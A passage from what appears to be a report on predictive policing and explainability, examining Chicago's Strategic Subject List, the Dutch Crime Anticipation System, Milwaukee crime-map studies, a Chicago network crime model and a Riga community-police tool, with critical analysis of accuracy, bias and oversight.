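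The scores did identify people in danger. More than a third of those with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. Some of those events had probably raised the scores, although The New York Times judged this effect to be small. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) later trained a separate model on the records of almost 644,000 people and described its accuracy on new cases as strikingly high. Their result supports the premise that police records can identify likely victims, but it does not justify the SSL or what officers did with it.

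Supporters also argued that the list directed help to people at high risk. Under a programme called Custom Notifications, police, community members and social services visited them and offered job training, education and addiction treatment. *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) quotes a police spokesman who compared the score to a credit score and said that it was "not used for enforcement". The model left out race, gender and neighbourhood, and Wernick said his tests found that people of different races with the same risk received the same score. Lewin told South Side Weekly that people who continued to offend could face heavier penalties because of their criminal history, not their score. He also defended keeping the model's workings secret, saying that a gang that understood them might use the model to find vulnerable rivals.

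Critics answered that nobody outside the department could check these assurances. Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois objected that the police dismissed every criticism as applying to an old version. Her organisation had asked, without success, for records of who was offered social services and who accepted them. According to Chicago magazine, police attempted 1,024 notifications in 2016 and completed 558, and 26 people attended a meeting where officials offered support. The ACLU of Illinois argued that the list was not harmless, because it brought armed officers to people's doors and exposed them to tougher prosecution. The department's directive stated that prosecutors would seek the highest possible charges against anyone in the notification programme whom police later arrested.

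The list was also far less selective than officials had suggested. The spokesman said about 1,400 people scored 480 or more, but in the released data the top 1,400 scores started at 429. The police superintendent had blamed about 1,400 people for much of the city's gun violence, but the 1,400 with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 percent of it in 2016. The department said people came to its attention at a score of 250, and Posadas counted 287,404 people above that level. The system was built on arrest records, which reflect where police patrol, and 56 percent of Black men in their twenties had a score. A critic argued in Time that an officer who sees a high score will be quicker to suspect a person and to perceive danger.

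The Inspector General found that everyone with a score had been arrested in the preceding four years, so one earlier criticism of the list was wrong. Posadas had reported that more than 126,000 people on it had never been arrested or been victims of a crime. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the published attributes covered only certain types of arrest, so a person arrested for something else would appear to have no arrests.

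The two sides disagreed more about what would happen to the people the model identified than about whether it could find people in danger. The police argument depended on keeping help separate from punishment, but the department's own documents show that it did not separate them. District commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme of enhanced prosecution, and officers began mentioning scores in arrest reports in March 2015.

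### The Inspector General's review

The programme ended on 1 November 2019, having received $3.8 million in federal grants. The funding had run out a month earlier, and the department had no plan to continue without it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General published its review in January 2020. The review covered version 5 and the final version, which replaced scores with risk tiers.

The review called the scores unreliable as a basis for police work. They had not changed between August 2016 and January 2019, although Wernick had said that events of the past few months mattered most. A man shot in 2017, for example, would have kept his earlier score. A small share of people also had errors in their records. Some records lacked the person's age at the latest arrest, the attribute with the greatest weight, and others showed criminal activity after the person's recorded death.

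Arrests counted toward a person's score even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. People who had never been arrested had no score, even if they had survived a gunshot, because the department had no unique identifier for them. This was a serious omission because the programme was meant to protect potential victims.

Every sworn officer could look up the scores, whatever their duties, and nobody monitored how officers used them. The sheriff's office had an agreement to use the scores, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them, although senior police staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access. Personnel at these agencies said they had no guidelines for interpreting the scores. In 2016, the department had cited "repeated quantitative evaluations" of the model, but the Inspector General's review found that neither the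 department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

The Inspector General recommended deleting the scores from police databases, telling commanders the programme had ended, ensuring outside agencies could no longer see the scores, and treating arrests differently from convictions in any future model. The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the end of the programme and said police should never have used it. The city has kept the anonymous data online as a historical record.

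### Contesting a score based on other people's arrests

To challenge his score of 3, Tom, from the invented network, would first have needed to know that he had one. According to the department's description of its home visits, visitors told people they were at very high risk of being shot or of shooting someone, but the description does not mention telling them why.

To look for errors in his score, Tom would have needed to see the arrest that linked him to Marcus, the arrest that linked Marcus to Pete, the dates of both, and that his score would fall to 1 if either arrest were removed. His own criminal record would not have helped, because none of it affected the score. The police might have confused him with another Tom, or arrested him with Marcus only because both were at the same party. He could not have checked the arrest of Marcus and Pete himself, since he was not there.

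Showing Tom that arrest would also have revealed something about Marcus. Lewin said that adult arrest records in Chicago had long been public, which weakens this objection for adults but not for juveniles. Lewin's worry about gangs is a stronger argument against publishing everyone's links than against showing Tom his own. If disclosure would have endangered someone, an independent reviewer with access to the records could have checked the link for Tom, provided the reviewer also had the power to correct the score and notify every agency that had received it.

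Even if all the facts were correct, Tom could have objected to how the police used them. His friendship with Marcus was relevant to a warning that he was in danger, whether or not the arrest had led to a conviction, but Pete's death was no reason to seek a heavier charge against him. Tom would therefore have needed to know which decisions the score had influenced, and nobody could have told him because the department kept no record of how the score was used.

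Under version 5, a person could have contested a wrongly recorded arrest or shooting, but not his age. Posadas asked what someone could do to lower his score apart from getting older. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so even getting older would not have lowered a score during that period.

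## Dutch police officers and the Crime Anticipation System

The Chicago police kept no record of how officers used the SSL scores, but in the Netherlands a researcher spent 31 months watching what police staff did with forecasts from the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Dutch police used from 2015 to 2025. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports the findings, and *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a longer account. CAS is not a graph model, but this report includes it because the researchers observed its use for so long and because the staff who worked with it asked for explanations and did not get them.

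### From crime records to a map

Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) call CAS "predictive mapping", as opposed to the scoring of individuals in Chicago. Police data scientists in Amsterdam built it to help with frequent, serious crimes. One of them, Willems, lists home burglary, mugging and robbery in the presentation *CAS*. The police did not buy PredPol because they preferred not to share sensitive data with an outside company. After pilots in several cities, they introduced CAS nationally in 2017, according to the HSD Foundation's *National Police Able to Predict Crime with New Big Data System* (2017).

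CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. In the version that Waardenburg describes, each square had 76 rows of data, one for every two weeks over about three years. A row contained 28 facts about crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 about the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households. It also recorded whether the crime in question occurred in the two weeks that followed. From these rows, CAS learned a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a crime as

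$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{47}x_{47})}}$$

where each $x$ is one of the 47 facts and each $b$ is its learned weight. TxGNN uses the same function to turn a sum into a number between 0 and 1, but CAS has no edges and no message passing. Crimes in neighbouring squares can affect a forecast only if someone has already counted them as one of the facts.

The justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS used neighbourhood statistics, including income and household composition, until the end of 2022. He described the remaining data as crime reports from citizens and businesses. The Algorithm Register's official description, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, also lists the number of known suspects living near a square. That number depends more on past police work than a victim's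 report does, because the police must already have identified the suspects.

Every week, CAS coloured the squares on a map whose probability exceeded a threshold, with darker colours for higher probabilities. Staff at a police team's information hub combined the map with other police information and wrote a recommendation, and managers decided where to send people. Patrol officers received their instructions at the briefing before a shift and did not work from the map themselves.

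### The intelligence officers and their task

From October 2016 to April 2019, Waardenburg observed an intelligence department of about 15 people at a police station in a large Dutch city. She spent 565 hours there, attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, and interviewed 33 people, including data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the department's work and showed newcomers how to use CAS.

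Before CAS, the intelligence officers had searched databases on request, a low-status job that required little knowledge of technology or police work. After a trial of CAS in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the Police Academy proposed that these officers also adjust the forecasts to local events, add detail and explain why a crime was likely. The data scientists agreed, but one told Waardenburg that intelligence officers did not have to interpret the technical side and "just get the maps", so the officers had to explain forecasts to managers without being given an explanation themselves.

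### From full lists to the officers' own advice

Waardenburg and her colleagues call the officers' first role "messenger". To write the weekly overview, an officer made 168 menu selections, one for each of 42 periods of the week and four types of crime, and typed every coloured square into a document. In one management meeting, an officer whom Waardenburg calls Eva said that she had struggled to interpret the forecasts. She had decided to take CAS "at face value" and present the full list, assuming that managers probably knew what the forecasts were based on. They did not, and one of them, Rudy, said that managers were quick to ignore forecasts that were too broad.

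The officers then took on the role of interpreting the forecasts. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show how CAS had reached each forecast, but received a list of its variables, so they looked for reasons in the police databases. For example, CAS often forecast burglaries for the morning. People who come home to a burgled house can only report when they were out, such as from 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded from the burglary reports that CAS used the start of this period as the time of the crime.

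This choice can matter a lot. Suppose three victims report burglaries between 08:00 and 18:00, between 08:30 and 17:30, and between 13:00 and 15:00.

| Period | Burglaries by starting time | Burglaries spread evenly over the reported hours |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 16:00–20:00 | 0 | 0.4 |

Starting times make the morning look most dangerous, although they partly reflect when people leave for work. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. An officer also reported that CAS was forecasting car burglaries in a place where cars were not allowed, and a data scientist answered that it was a parking area. Waardenburg does not say whether the officer or the data scientist was right.

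The officers had more success with the managers, who wanted short documents with concrete details. They cut the weekly forecasts from an average of 28 periods and 56 locations to five periods and two locations. They also removed burglary forecasts for places without a burglary the week before. This made the list more believable, but it also discarded the forecasts that could have given managers information that wasn't already in the previous week's records.

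The officers added possible reasons to the remaining forecasts, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts. If CAS kept highlighting the same place, an officer called Joey checked whether one suspect was active there, so that he could add a name and a picture. The CAS map showed only areas, and its designers had left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. Van Weel later assured parliament that the output of CAS always concerned an area and never a person. But officers at this station could attach a suspect's name to a forecast before it reached a manager, without knowing whether that person's crimes had influenced the forecast.

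In their last role, as curators, the officers chose the problems themselves. At their request, the local IT desk built an Excel-based tool for labelling and analysing police reports. The tool calculated likely crime times from the whole reported period, and the officers could see how it did this, but it made no predictions. One of the officers, Wendy, said that they now identified a problem first and then checked whether CAS supported their judgement.

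By then, their presentation to managers had shrunk to a single slide. On one such slide, they recommended alcohol and drug tests for road users on weekend nights, mainly at certain locations, because of disorderly behaviour, but did not mention where the advice came from. The head of the intelligence department had told his staff that managers needed a clear recommendation and that "we shouldn't bother them with what kind of tools we used".

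### What the managers relied on

The managers usually followed this advice. Waardenburg reports that they never noticed the officers had replaced the forecasts. One manager, Harry, said he expected the recommendations to have added value because people who knew about CAS had thought about them. He also said that CAS gave direction to police work and kept officers from driving around in circles. Managers wrote in an email that they were sending a specialised team to an area for two weeks because of the burglary predictions.

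The managers believed that they were using CAS, but they relied on the intelligence officers' account of it, and those officers had discarded much of what the algorithm produced. This was therefore neither blind acceptance of the algorithm nor rejection of it. Suppose the officers make ten recommendations in a month, only three of them drawn from CAS, and the managers follow nine. A study that logged only the managers' decisions would report 90 percent reliance on CAS, although CAS could have influenced at most three of those decisions.

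The officers' judgement may have been better than the forecasts, because they used more sources than CAS and talked to patrol officers about locks, parking and street lighting. But the study does not compare their accuracy with that of CAS, and the officers preferred their own crime times because these were "more explainable". Like Karim, they may have caught the wrong predictions but also rejected some right ones. The managers could not find out, because they would have attributed any success or failure of the advice to CAS.

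### Whether an explanation would have helped

The intelligence officers wanted explanations for a practical reason. One of them, Fred, said that if a forecast reflected many past crimes in an area, he could suggest patrols there. If it came from data about the residents, such as signs of wealth, he thought the police should warn people and get them to improve their locks. Wendy said that even the top three reasons for each forecast would be better than nothing.

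Waardenburg describes the gap between the officers and the model as impassable, and says that the amount of data and the number of forecasts made CAS opaque in practice even to the data scientists. That seems too strong for a logistic regression. Multiplying each fact by its weight shows exactly how much it adds to the sum in the formula. Take two invented squares with the same colour on the map:

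| Contribution to the sum | Square 1 | Square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value $b_0$ | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Burglaries in the past two weeks | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Older burglaries | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Population and housing | +0.3 | +2.5 |
| Total | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Probability of a burglary | 4.7% | 4.7% |

By Fred's reasoning, the first square needs a patrol and the second needs better locks. If the published description of CAS is complete, the data scientists could have supplied a table like this for every coloured square. The obstacle was at least partly organisational, as the data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and saw no need for the officers to understand the model.

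Even with the table, Fred would have had to do some guesswork. House prices, household types and residents' ages tend to vary together, so the model can weight them in several ways and produce almost the same forecasts. A high contribution from population data also does not show that the locks are poor. And the table would not have revealed the problem with burglary times, which came from how someone had prepared the data for the model. An officer who knew how victims fill in reports was better placed to find that problem.

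Explanations might therefore have led the officers to keep some forecasts that they discarded, but would probably not have changed what the managers believed. The managers had asked for as little information as possible, and during presentations they checked their phones instead of looking at the figures. A line on each slide stating whether the advice came from CAS, the officers' own analysis or both would have been more useful to them. Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on the work of intermediaries like these officers and monitoring it closely, so that they do not go from translating forecasts to replacing them.

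The study also cannot establish that the lack of explanations caused the officers to replace CAS, because it includes no station where officers received explanations. The officers had other motives to replace it, since managers rewarded short, confident advice and the officers gained what Wendy called "a seat at the table". They might still have preferred their own conclusions even with a full explanation of every forecast.

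It is also uncertain how far the findings apply elsewhere. At regional and national meetings, intelligence officers from other stations also spoke of the need to replace forecasts, so the station was probably not unique. But all these officers worked for the same hierarchical organisation. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes a company developing AI for hiring, where developers went back and forth between excluding experts' knowledge and including it. Similar contact with experts might have forced the Dutch data scientists to take the complaint about burglary times seriously.

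### Burglary figures and the end of CAS

While the officers were acting as interpreters, the station won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47 percent in a year, and managers gave CAS much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that burglars may have moved to cybercrime instead. There was also no comparison with similar areas that did not use CAS. Since the officers were already deleting most forecasts and adding their own information, even a fall caused by better patrols would be weak evidence that the model worked. To separate the model's effect from the officers', the police could have chosen at random each week whether to patrol the places CAS ranked highest or those the officers preferred.

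In *Predictive policing*, an evaluation of the national pilot, Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst warned that the result depends on what police do with a forecast, however good it is. A decade later, the minister, Van Weel, could not give parliament a measured effect on crime. He said that CAS had helped in several teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear and the results of prevention are hard to measure.

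He also said that the police had received no indications of actual discrimination, although Amnesty International had warned that CAS could adopt and reinforce existing prejudices. The lack of indications is weak reassurance, because the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) found that the police did not check CAS for bias, and a resident who saw more patrols would have had no obvious way of knowing that they were there because of a forecast.

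The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025. According to van Weel, the criteria set for it no longer met current standards, and the police judged that the benefits did not justify the effort of fixing it. At the station Waardenburg studied, the change may have made little difference to patrols, because by 2019 the intelligence officers were already writing their advice without CAS.

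## What police, analysts and residents ask of crime forecasts

Waardenburg's study of CAS covered police staff and data scientists but not residents. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) gave police and members of the public the same crime map and interviewed each person after they had used it. In 2019, they recruited 60 people in the Milwaukee area of Wisconsin: 39 residents with no relevant background, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven police officers who had worked with crime maps before.

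### One month of crime, 48 maps

The map was not a graph model. It used kernel density estimation (KDE), one of the most common methods in police crime analysis, which replaces each recorded crime with a small hill of risk and adds up the hills. The height of the map at a place $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n h^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{d(x, x_i)}{h}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the location of crime $i$, $n$ is the number of crimes, $d$ is a distance and $K$ is the shape of the hill. The bandwidth $h$ sets how wide each hill is. Participants could choose from four shapes, four bandwidths and three ways of measuring distance, which makes 48 possible maps of the same crimes.

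These choices can change which places seem dangerous. Suppose police recorded two thefts on block 3 of a street and two on block 7, and each theft counts equally toward every block within the bandwidth.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded thefts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Thefts within one block | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
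| Thefts within two blocks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the narrow bandwidth, the map shows two hotspots with a quiet block between them. With the wide one, the quiet block becomes the hottest place on the street, although the police recorded no theft there. Readers can find the four thefts behind the peak without an explanation method, but they need to know that someone chose the bandwidth and that another choice would have moved the hotspot.

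Participants worked with three maps, whose clusters ranged from distinct to merged. For each map, they estimated how many hotspots there were and how many patrol cars were needed. They also placed five circles, each showing the area one car could cover.

### Officers and the first map

None of the seven officers changed the settings, even when the researchers urged them to. The residents and technical participants were much more inclined to experiment and make new maps. One officer said the default map was fine because algorithms are usually designed to give satisfactory results.

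Haque and colleagues call this anchoring bias, or relying too heavily on the first information one receives. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because everyone started from the same default settings. A test for anchoring would give officers different first maps at random and check whether their answers depended on which map they saw first. The sample was also very small. If a third of all officers would change the settings, a random group of seven would still include none of them about 6 percent of the time.

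The officers may also have had a good reason to leave the settings alone, since changing the bandwidth arbitrarily does not make a map more accurate. They studied the map closely, comparing its hotspots with intersections they knew and areas where they believed robbers lived. It is more worrying that they used it mainly to confirm what they already thought. A map based on police records may match an officer's beliefs because both reflect where the police have worked before, in which case the match is not independent evidence for those beliefs.

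The results on counting hotspots are less clear than the paper suggests. Its main text says that officers significantly overestimated the number of hotspots, while the other two groups came much closer. Its appendix gives these averages:

| Group | Lowest estimate: excess over reference count | Highest estimate: excess over reference count |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Technical participants | 15.6 | 21.2 |
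| Police officers | 13.4 | 18.3 |

All three groups' estimates were above the reference counts, and the technical participants' were the furthest above. The main text suggests that police work may lead officers to overestimate crime, but this cannot explain why the technical participants, who had no police experience, were further off. The residents came closest and were the least confident in their performance. The researchers had agreed on the reference counts among themselves, so those counts were also a judgement.

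The groups disagreed about the purpose of a patrol when they placed patrol cars on the map. Residents and technical participants spread the five circles out so that most neighbourhoods would see some police. Officers put them close together so that officers in trouble could get help quickly, and asked for more than five. The groups could have placed the cars differently even if everyone understood the map perfectly.

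### Objections from each group

Many residents questioned why the police wanted the map. One compared it to a speed trap, which puts officers where they can collect the most money instead of where the danger is greatest. Others feared racial profiling or described bystanders' videos that contradicted police reports. But residents also saw uses for a public crime map, such as choosing where to buy a house.

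The technical participants shared many of these concerns and added one about analysts, who they knew could easily adjust or select data to get a particular result. One said he would doubt any claim that a map was "efficient and fair" if nobody had challenged the person who made it. Several also described how patrols generate the records that justify more patrols.

Officers complained that the map showed where crime had risen but not why. They wanted to see district boundaries, because gangs might be active on a border between two districts. They also wanted links between types of crime, and information from investigations. One officer had received predictions without learning which algorithm produced them, and said some did not match what the team knew from working in the area.

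Another officer described calls about a "suspicious" person in which the caller could give no reason for the suspicion, but the police have to respond anyway. The officers said that their real-time maps used calls for service, so a caller's prejudice could appear on such a map as demand for policing.

*Understanding Law Enforcement and Common Peoples’ Perspectives on Designing Explainable Crime Mapping* (Haque, Weathington and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the same 60 participants, concentrates on what they wanted explained. People without a technical background had little desire to learn how the algorithm worked, but they asked how the police had collected the data. Officers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm and also worried about the records. One pointed out that a record may still be labeled a robbery after the caller's report turns out to be wrong. To address both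 groups' concerns, an explanation would have to show where each record came from and whether an investigation had confirmed it.

Residents may have learned more from changing the settings than from a list of influential crimes. Haque and colleagues observed that people who changed the settings learned that hotspots are estimates and not objective facts. They call the result "informed mistrust", in which participants could describe both good and harmful uses. This seems close to what appropriate reliance requires, but the study did not test whether participants became better at rejecting a misleading map.

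### Chicago as a network of influences

In 2022, Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues published a Chicago crime model that, unlike the Milwaukee map, is a graph model. It divides the city into tiles about 300 metres across and keeps separate daily series for violent crimes, property crimes and arrests in each tile. Each series is a node. A directed edge runs from one series to another if past events in the first help to predict the second better than the second's own past does. The developers call this a Granger network, after a statistical test that uses the same idea.

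Suppose the police record a theft in tile R on 10 percent of all days, but on 20 percent of the days that come eleven days after a theft in tile S. If R's own history does not explain the difference, the algorithm adds an edge from S to R with a delay of eleven days. For each combination of source, target and delay, it learns a small model that estimates the probability of a crime in the target from the source's recent history. The forecast for R is a weighted combination of these probabilities. For Chicago, the algorithm examined about 2.6 billion such associations.

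The model uses no message passing, so it is not a GNN. In principle, this makes a forecast easier to explain, because the police could list the tiles, dates and weights behind it. But the list might be very long, since the developers found influences from tiles up to about six miles away. Like a correlation edge, an edge from S to R does not show that thefts in S cause thefts in R.

### What an AUC of 0.9 means for a patrol

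The developers report an average AUC of about 0.9 for forecasts made a week ahead, which means that a day with a recorded crime scores higher than a day without one about 90 percent of the time. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues used the same measure for edges.

The developers calculated the AUC separately for each tile, so it measures how well the model picks out the riskier days in one place. A commander deciding where to send one spare patrol tonight needs to compare risk between places. She also needs to know how often a warning is right, which depends on how common crime is.

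In the published data for Chicago, property crime occurs on about 7 percent of tile-days, where a tile-day is one tile on one day. If the police set the threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of these crimes, the model typically also flags 32 percent of the tile-days without one. For 1,000 tile-days, this gives roughly:

| | Property crime recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 298 | 354 |
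| Not flagged | 14 | 632 | 646 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about one warning in six would be followed by a recorded crime, and the police would have to cover a third of the city. The highest precision the developers report for property crime in Chicago is 43 percent, which presumably requires a stricter threshold that misses more crimes. They also count a forecast as correct if the crime happens a day early or late, even though a patrol sent on the forecast day would miss it.

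The paper also reports 93 percent accuracy for property crime. Since 93 percent of tile-days have no property crime, a forecast of none anywhere would be about as accurate.

Better evidence for a patrol decision comes from Portland, Oregon, where the US National Institute of Justice held a forecasting competition in 2017. Entrants were scored partly on how much more concentrated crime was in the areas they flagged than in the city as a whole. Rotaru's Chicago team beat the best entry in 119 of 120 comparisons, but it worked with the data afterwards, while the entrants had submitted their forecasts before the crimes happened. Neither result shows that a patrol would have prevented any crime.

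### A simulated rise in crime

In a University of Chicago press release, Chattopadhyay called the model a "digital twin" that can simulate what happens if crime or enforcement increases in one area. To study the police, the developers simulated a 10 percent rise in violent or property crime and recorded how predicted arrests changed in each neighbourhood.

Averaged over the city, predicted arrests fell by about 30 percent. They tended to rise in wealthier neighbourhoods and fall in poorer ones. The developers argue that when crime increases, police with limited resources prioritise wealthy areas and have less left for the others. An earlier version, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), called this a "possible explanation", which is a better description because the model had no data on where the police were. Its edges are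 also correlations, so changing an input shows how the model responds, but the real police might respond differently.

The developers therefore looked for the same pattern in the records without using the model. Between 2014 and 2017, crime in Chicago rose from February to the summer by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor areas. Arrests per crime rose in the wealthier areas compared with the city average and fell in the others. This makes the finding more credible, although summer may also change which crimes people commit and how easily police can make an arrest.

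The evidence is weaker outside Chicago. A Santa Fe Institute press release describes a police response that led to more arrests in wealthier areas and says the results were consistent in eight cities. But the developers had arrest data only for Chicago. When they simulated a rise in crime in the other cities, the model predicted fewer recorded crimes in poorer areas. They suggested that police had moved elsewhere, but the same pattern could appear if residents stopped calling the police.

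The finding is compatible with Lum and Isaac's simulation in Oakland, which sent police disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac used drug crimes, which Rotaru's team excluded. Residents of a poor neighbourhood may well experience both too many drug stops and too little help after a burglary.

*Watching the Watchers*, a post presenting the research, argues that open data and open code let the public use a crime-forecasting model to hold the state to account. It also concedes that the crime records may be biased. The developers used only serious violent crimes and offences that do not usually come to be recorded through an officer's own initiative, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

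### Different conclusions from the same bias

In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) asked seven members of community organisations, six researchers and five people from the public sector, including two police officers, what should follow from such evidence. The interviewees were from in and around Chicago. No police department was using the model at the time.

| Interviewee | What the bias meant | What should follow |
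|---|---|---|
| Senior academic researcher | Poor neighbourhoods get both too much and too little policing | A better distribution of patrols |
| Police officer | Police go where the data show crime | More police in Black and Latino areas, and better technology |
| Community leader with personal experience of the justice system | The data come from a racist system | No use of such tools |
| Researcher working with victims of police violence | Police have an incentive to obscure what they do | Independent data on police misconduct |
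| Community organiser | The city has long neglected some neighbourhoods | Investment in healthy communities |

The police officer denied that there was any bias but still wanted the tool. The developers had warned against reading their results as a case for more enforcement in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. They recommended allocating police according to need, but a commander could easily describe extra patrols in high-crime areas that way. One developer told Ziosi and Pruss that he or she did not want police to base patrol decisions directly on the tool. The code is public, so the developers have little control over whether police do this.

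The interviews show a range of opinions but not how common each one is. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people, of whom 18 agreed to take part. Only eight of those 18 already knew the model, so many answers were about policing in general. Ziosi and Pruss also say that they oppose such tools.

They connect the disagreements to people's positions in society and their experience of the police. This is plausible, but some of the disagreement is factual. One researcher said that the mere presence of police deters crime, while a community organiser saw that presence as enforcement rather than deterrence. Trials of patrols could provide evidence on whether police presence deters crime, but could not settle how much crime reduction would justify additional stops of innocent people.

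### Why this forecast, and why forecast this at all

An officer who sees predictions that contradict what the team knows about an area is asking why the model made them. A faithful explanation method can answer that question by showing which parts of the input affected the output. A resident who compares the map to a speed trap is asking why this should be forecast at all. Explanation methods can't answer that, because they take the model and its purpose as given.

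Suppose two cities run the same burglary model on the same records. One offers free locks in the areas with the highest forecasts, and the other stops and searches people there. Both cities would get the same forecasts and explanations, but a resident could reasonably accept the locks and object to the searches.

An explanation also does not show what the developers could have predicted instead. One of them told Ziosi and Pruss, "Why crime? No particular reason." The team had a general algorithm and wanted an important problem with plenty of data. A Chicago research group used complaints from the public to build a model that predicts police misconduct. A resident could read a complete list of the edges behind a burglary forecast and still not know why the city had chosen to predict burglaries rather than misconduct.

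Explanations can still help people judge whether a forecast should exist and what police should do with it. If a faithful method showed that hundreds of drug forecasts depended mainly on arrests by patrols, residents would have a strong reason to oppose using those forecasts to direct more patrols. If it showed that a costly model mostly repeated last year's counts, a city council could ask why it was paying for the model. Fred, the Dutch intelligence officer, wanted reasons so that he could choose between sending a patrol and recommending better locks.

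The Chicago simulation resembles an explanation by perturbation, but Rotaru's team applied it to the whole city and compared the results with neighbourhood wealth. This comparison made the simulation relevant to public policy. A list of influential tiles for a single forecast would not have shown how police treat rich and poor areas.

This reply is convincing if it claims only that explanations provide evidence. The interviewees considered the same bias and drew opposite conclusions, so the evidence did not decide the matter for them. Such evidence also does not have to come from a model. The senior researcher in the table said that nobody needed an algorithm to reach the developers' conclusions, and their own comparison of winter and summer supports this.

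An experiment with a real GNN adds evidence that residents could use. In *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026) deleted some of Chicago's crime records for 2022 to 2024 and measured the effect on forecasts from HAGEN, the model that learns its own edges. They treated a false alarm as potential over-policing and a missed crime as potential under-policing, and allocated each error to ethnic groups according to the neighbourhood's population. For example, a false alarm in a neighbourhood of 600 Black and 400 white residents adds 600 to the over-policing total for Black residents and 400 to the total for white residents.

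Deleting records from areas where one ethnic group was the majority generally reduced predicted over-policing of that group and increased predicted under-policing. Asian-majority areas were an exception, and deletions in Black-majority areas had the largest effect overall. The measure assumes that a patrol affects everyone in a neighbourhood equally, which is doubtful if officers stop some groups more often. Even so, the experiment shows that the model could predict less crime in an area if its residents stopped reporting crimes.

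Field trials are the most direct evidence on whether police should use forecasts at all. Jiang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Montevideo, Uruguay, which found no statistically significant reduction in crime from an American forecasting system compared with local analysts' work. A police force that got the same result would have little reason to buy the system, even if it explained its forecasts well.

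### Police and residents in Riga

In Milwaukee and Chicago, people commented on tools that others had designed. *Building A Civic Tool for Community-Police Engagement to Adapt Neighborhood Policing* (Annapureddy, Šeiko and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year project in Riga, Latvia, in which municipal police, city staff and non-governmental organisations helped to design one. The tool shows police records next to the results of a survey about how safe residents feel, so that a district police chief might notice a park with no recorded crime that many people avoid. It does not forecast crime or contain a graph model.

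Because participants could influence the design, disagreements about its purpose emerged early. The police at first treated safety as a matter of response times and efficient deployment. In a workshop, other groups raised illegal parking, alcohol and drug use in public places, and feelings of insecurity. The designers moved from mapping incidents to asking residents about their experiences. They also negotiated who should ask which questions. NGO volunteers asked about trust in the police, since people might not criticise officers to their faces, while patrol officers asked where people felt unsafe.

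The police still wanted something similar to what the Milwaukee officers had asked for, and expected the software to interpret the data automatically. District chiefs could read individual charts but struggled to combine several. But the designers had always intended the software to assist human judgement. Automatic interpretation would have saved the chiefs time, but it could have hidden the disagreement between records and residents that the software was supposed to show.

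The survey did give the police new information. One police interviewee said its results were totally different from the daily statistics. In a later survey of 100 people in another neighbourhood, officers heard about problems missing from their records, and the police took additional action on safety in public transport at night. Unlike residents in Milwaukee, these residents influenced what the police paid attention to.

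It is less certain that the project increased trust. The evidence comes from interviews with police, officials and others involved in the project, and nobody measured residents' trust before and after it. One author works for the Riga Municipal Police. In the first trial, patrol officers collected more than 100 responses, while the NGO volunteers and the district coordinator collected only a few. People who distrust the police are probably less willing to answer an officer's questions in the street, so the survey may have missed those whose views differed most from the records.

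The Riga study therefore supports the Milwaukee findings about police more than those about residents. NGOs represented the residents, who did not take part in the design directly, and whether the police needed a data tool at all does not seem to have been open for discussion. Annapureddy and colleagues mention a few similar projects, including one in Turin that brought police and social workers together to design a system for dealing with youth offending, but they describe such work inside police forces as rare.

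The district chiefs in Riga also controlled how the survey results were interpreted, because they could write comments beside each chart and the residents who had answered the questions could not. Annapureddy and colleagues suggest that a future version could let the different groups annotate the data together.

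## Misleading explanations in a bail-prediction experiment

A company that sells a prediction model can choose the explanation its customers see, which gives it more control than the district police chiefs in Riga, who could decide which comments appeared beside a chart. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether the choice of explanation could lead people with legal training to trust a model they would otherwise reject. Their bail model was a list of if-then rules, not a graph model, but explanations of graph models can mislead in the same way.

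### One model, three explanations

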